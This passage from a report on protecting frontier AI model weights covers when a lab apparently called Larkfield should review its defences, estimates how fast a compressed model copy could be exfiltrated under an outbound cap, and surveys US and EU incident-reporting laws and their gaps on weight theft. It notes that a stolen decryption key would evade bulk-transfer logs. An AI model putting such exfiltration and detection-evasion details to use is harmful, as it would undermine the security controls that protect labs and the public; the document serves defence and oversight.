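| New supplier | What its staff and software can reach, and whether two defences now depend on it |
| New model size | How long a copy takes to leave |
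| New serving feature | What new data goes out, and whether the feature creates new files or lets the model use tools |
| Incident at Larkfield or a supplier | Every credential involved and everything it could reach, from the date it was first exposed |
| Incident at another company | Whether Larkfield has the same weakness |
| AI models become much better at hacking | Attacker classes and the time limits in the tests |

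A smaller model may need more attention than a larger one. If Larkfield released an excellent 100 GB model, an attacker could exfiltrate a copy compressed 16-fold in 4.3 hours at the new cap, compared with 43 hours for the present model.

Most reviews can be short. It may take only an hour to confirm that a new supplier of office software can't reach anything important. A second training cluster would need a longer review because it affects almost every part of the map. Larkfield should also set a date for a full review, perhaps every three months, in case several small changes have added up to a large one.

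Reviews of long-term plans have to start much earlier. The SL5 Task Force wants AI laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they have already arranged the buildings and chips.

### What outsiders can check

Customers, regulators and the public can't run these tests themselves. They depend on what companies publish and on what the law makes companies report.

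California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they follow them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But a California Assembly analysis notes that the law sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company could therefore comply by honestly describing a weak security plan.

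New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the Act, a company's framework must explain how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Members of the public can report incidents too. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. These details aren't enough to judge whether the company's defences worked.

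Both laws have a large gap in how they cover theft. Under the RAISE Act, unauthorised access to weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's definition is almost the same. If a foreign state quietly copied Larkfield's weights and nobody was hurt, Larkfield might not have to report it under either law.

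The intrusion at Hugging Face exposed a similar gap. A California official told a hearing in August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI says it is far from clear whether the incident was reportable under the California, New York or Illinois laws. The public learned of OpenAI's part because the company chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents, and none of them triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

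Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with enough access could read test results and KMS logs that the public can't see. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they test the defences or only read about them.

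The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models who sign its security chapter agree to state which kinds of attacker their defences should withstand. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including theft of weights, within five days of learning of them. The code covers theft more directly than the American laws do, but the reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries of the companies' frameworks.

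Companies' public commitments can be hard for outsiders to check or enforce when the wording is ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but agreed that the wording was ambiguous.

Hugging Face's account is unusually detailed, but it comes from the victim, and noze points out that no independent investigator has publicly confirmed it. Dubach also notes, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, that finding no bulk transfer in the logs doesn't prove that nothing was taken. This matters for a company with encrypted weights because a decryption key is far too small to show up as a bulk transfer.

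An outsider couldn't learn from any of these sources how quickly Larkfield's staff respond to a stolen credential, or whether its outbound cap works. Larkfield could publish the date, pass condition and number of failures for each test without helping an attacker much. An auditor could then pick one test and ask to watch Larkfield repeat it.
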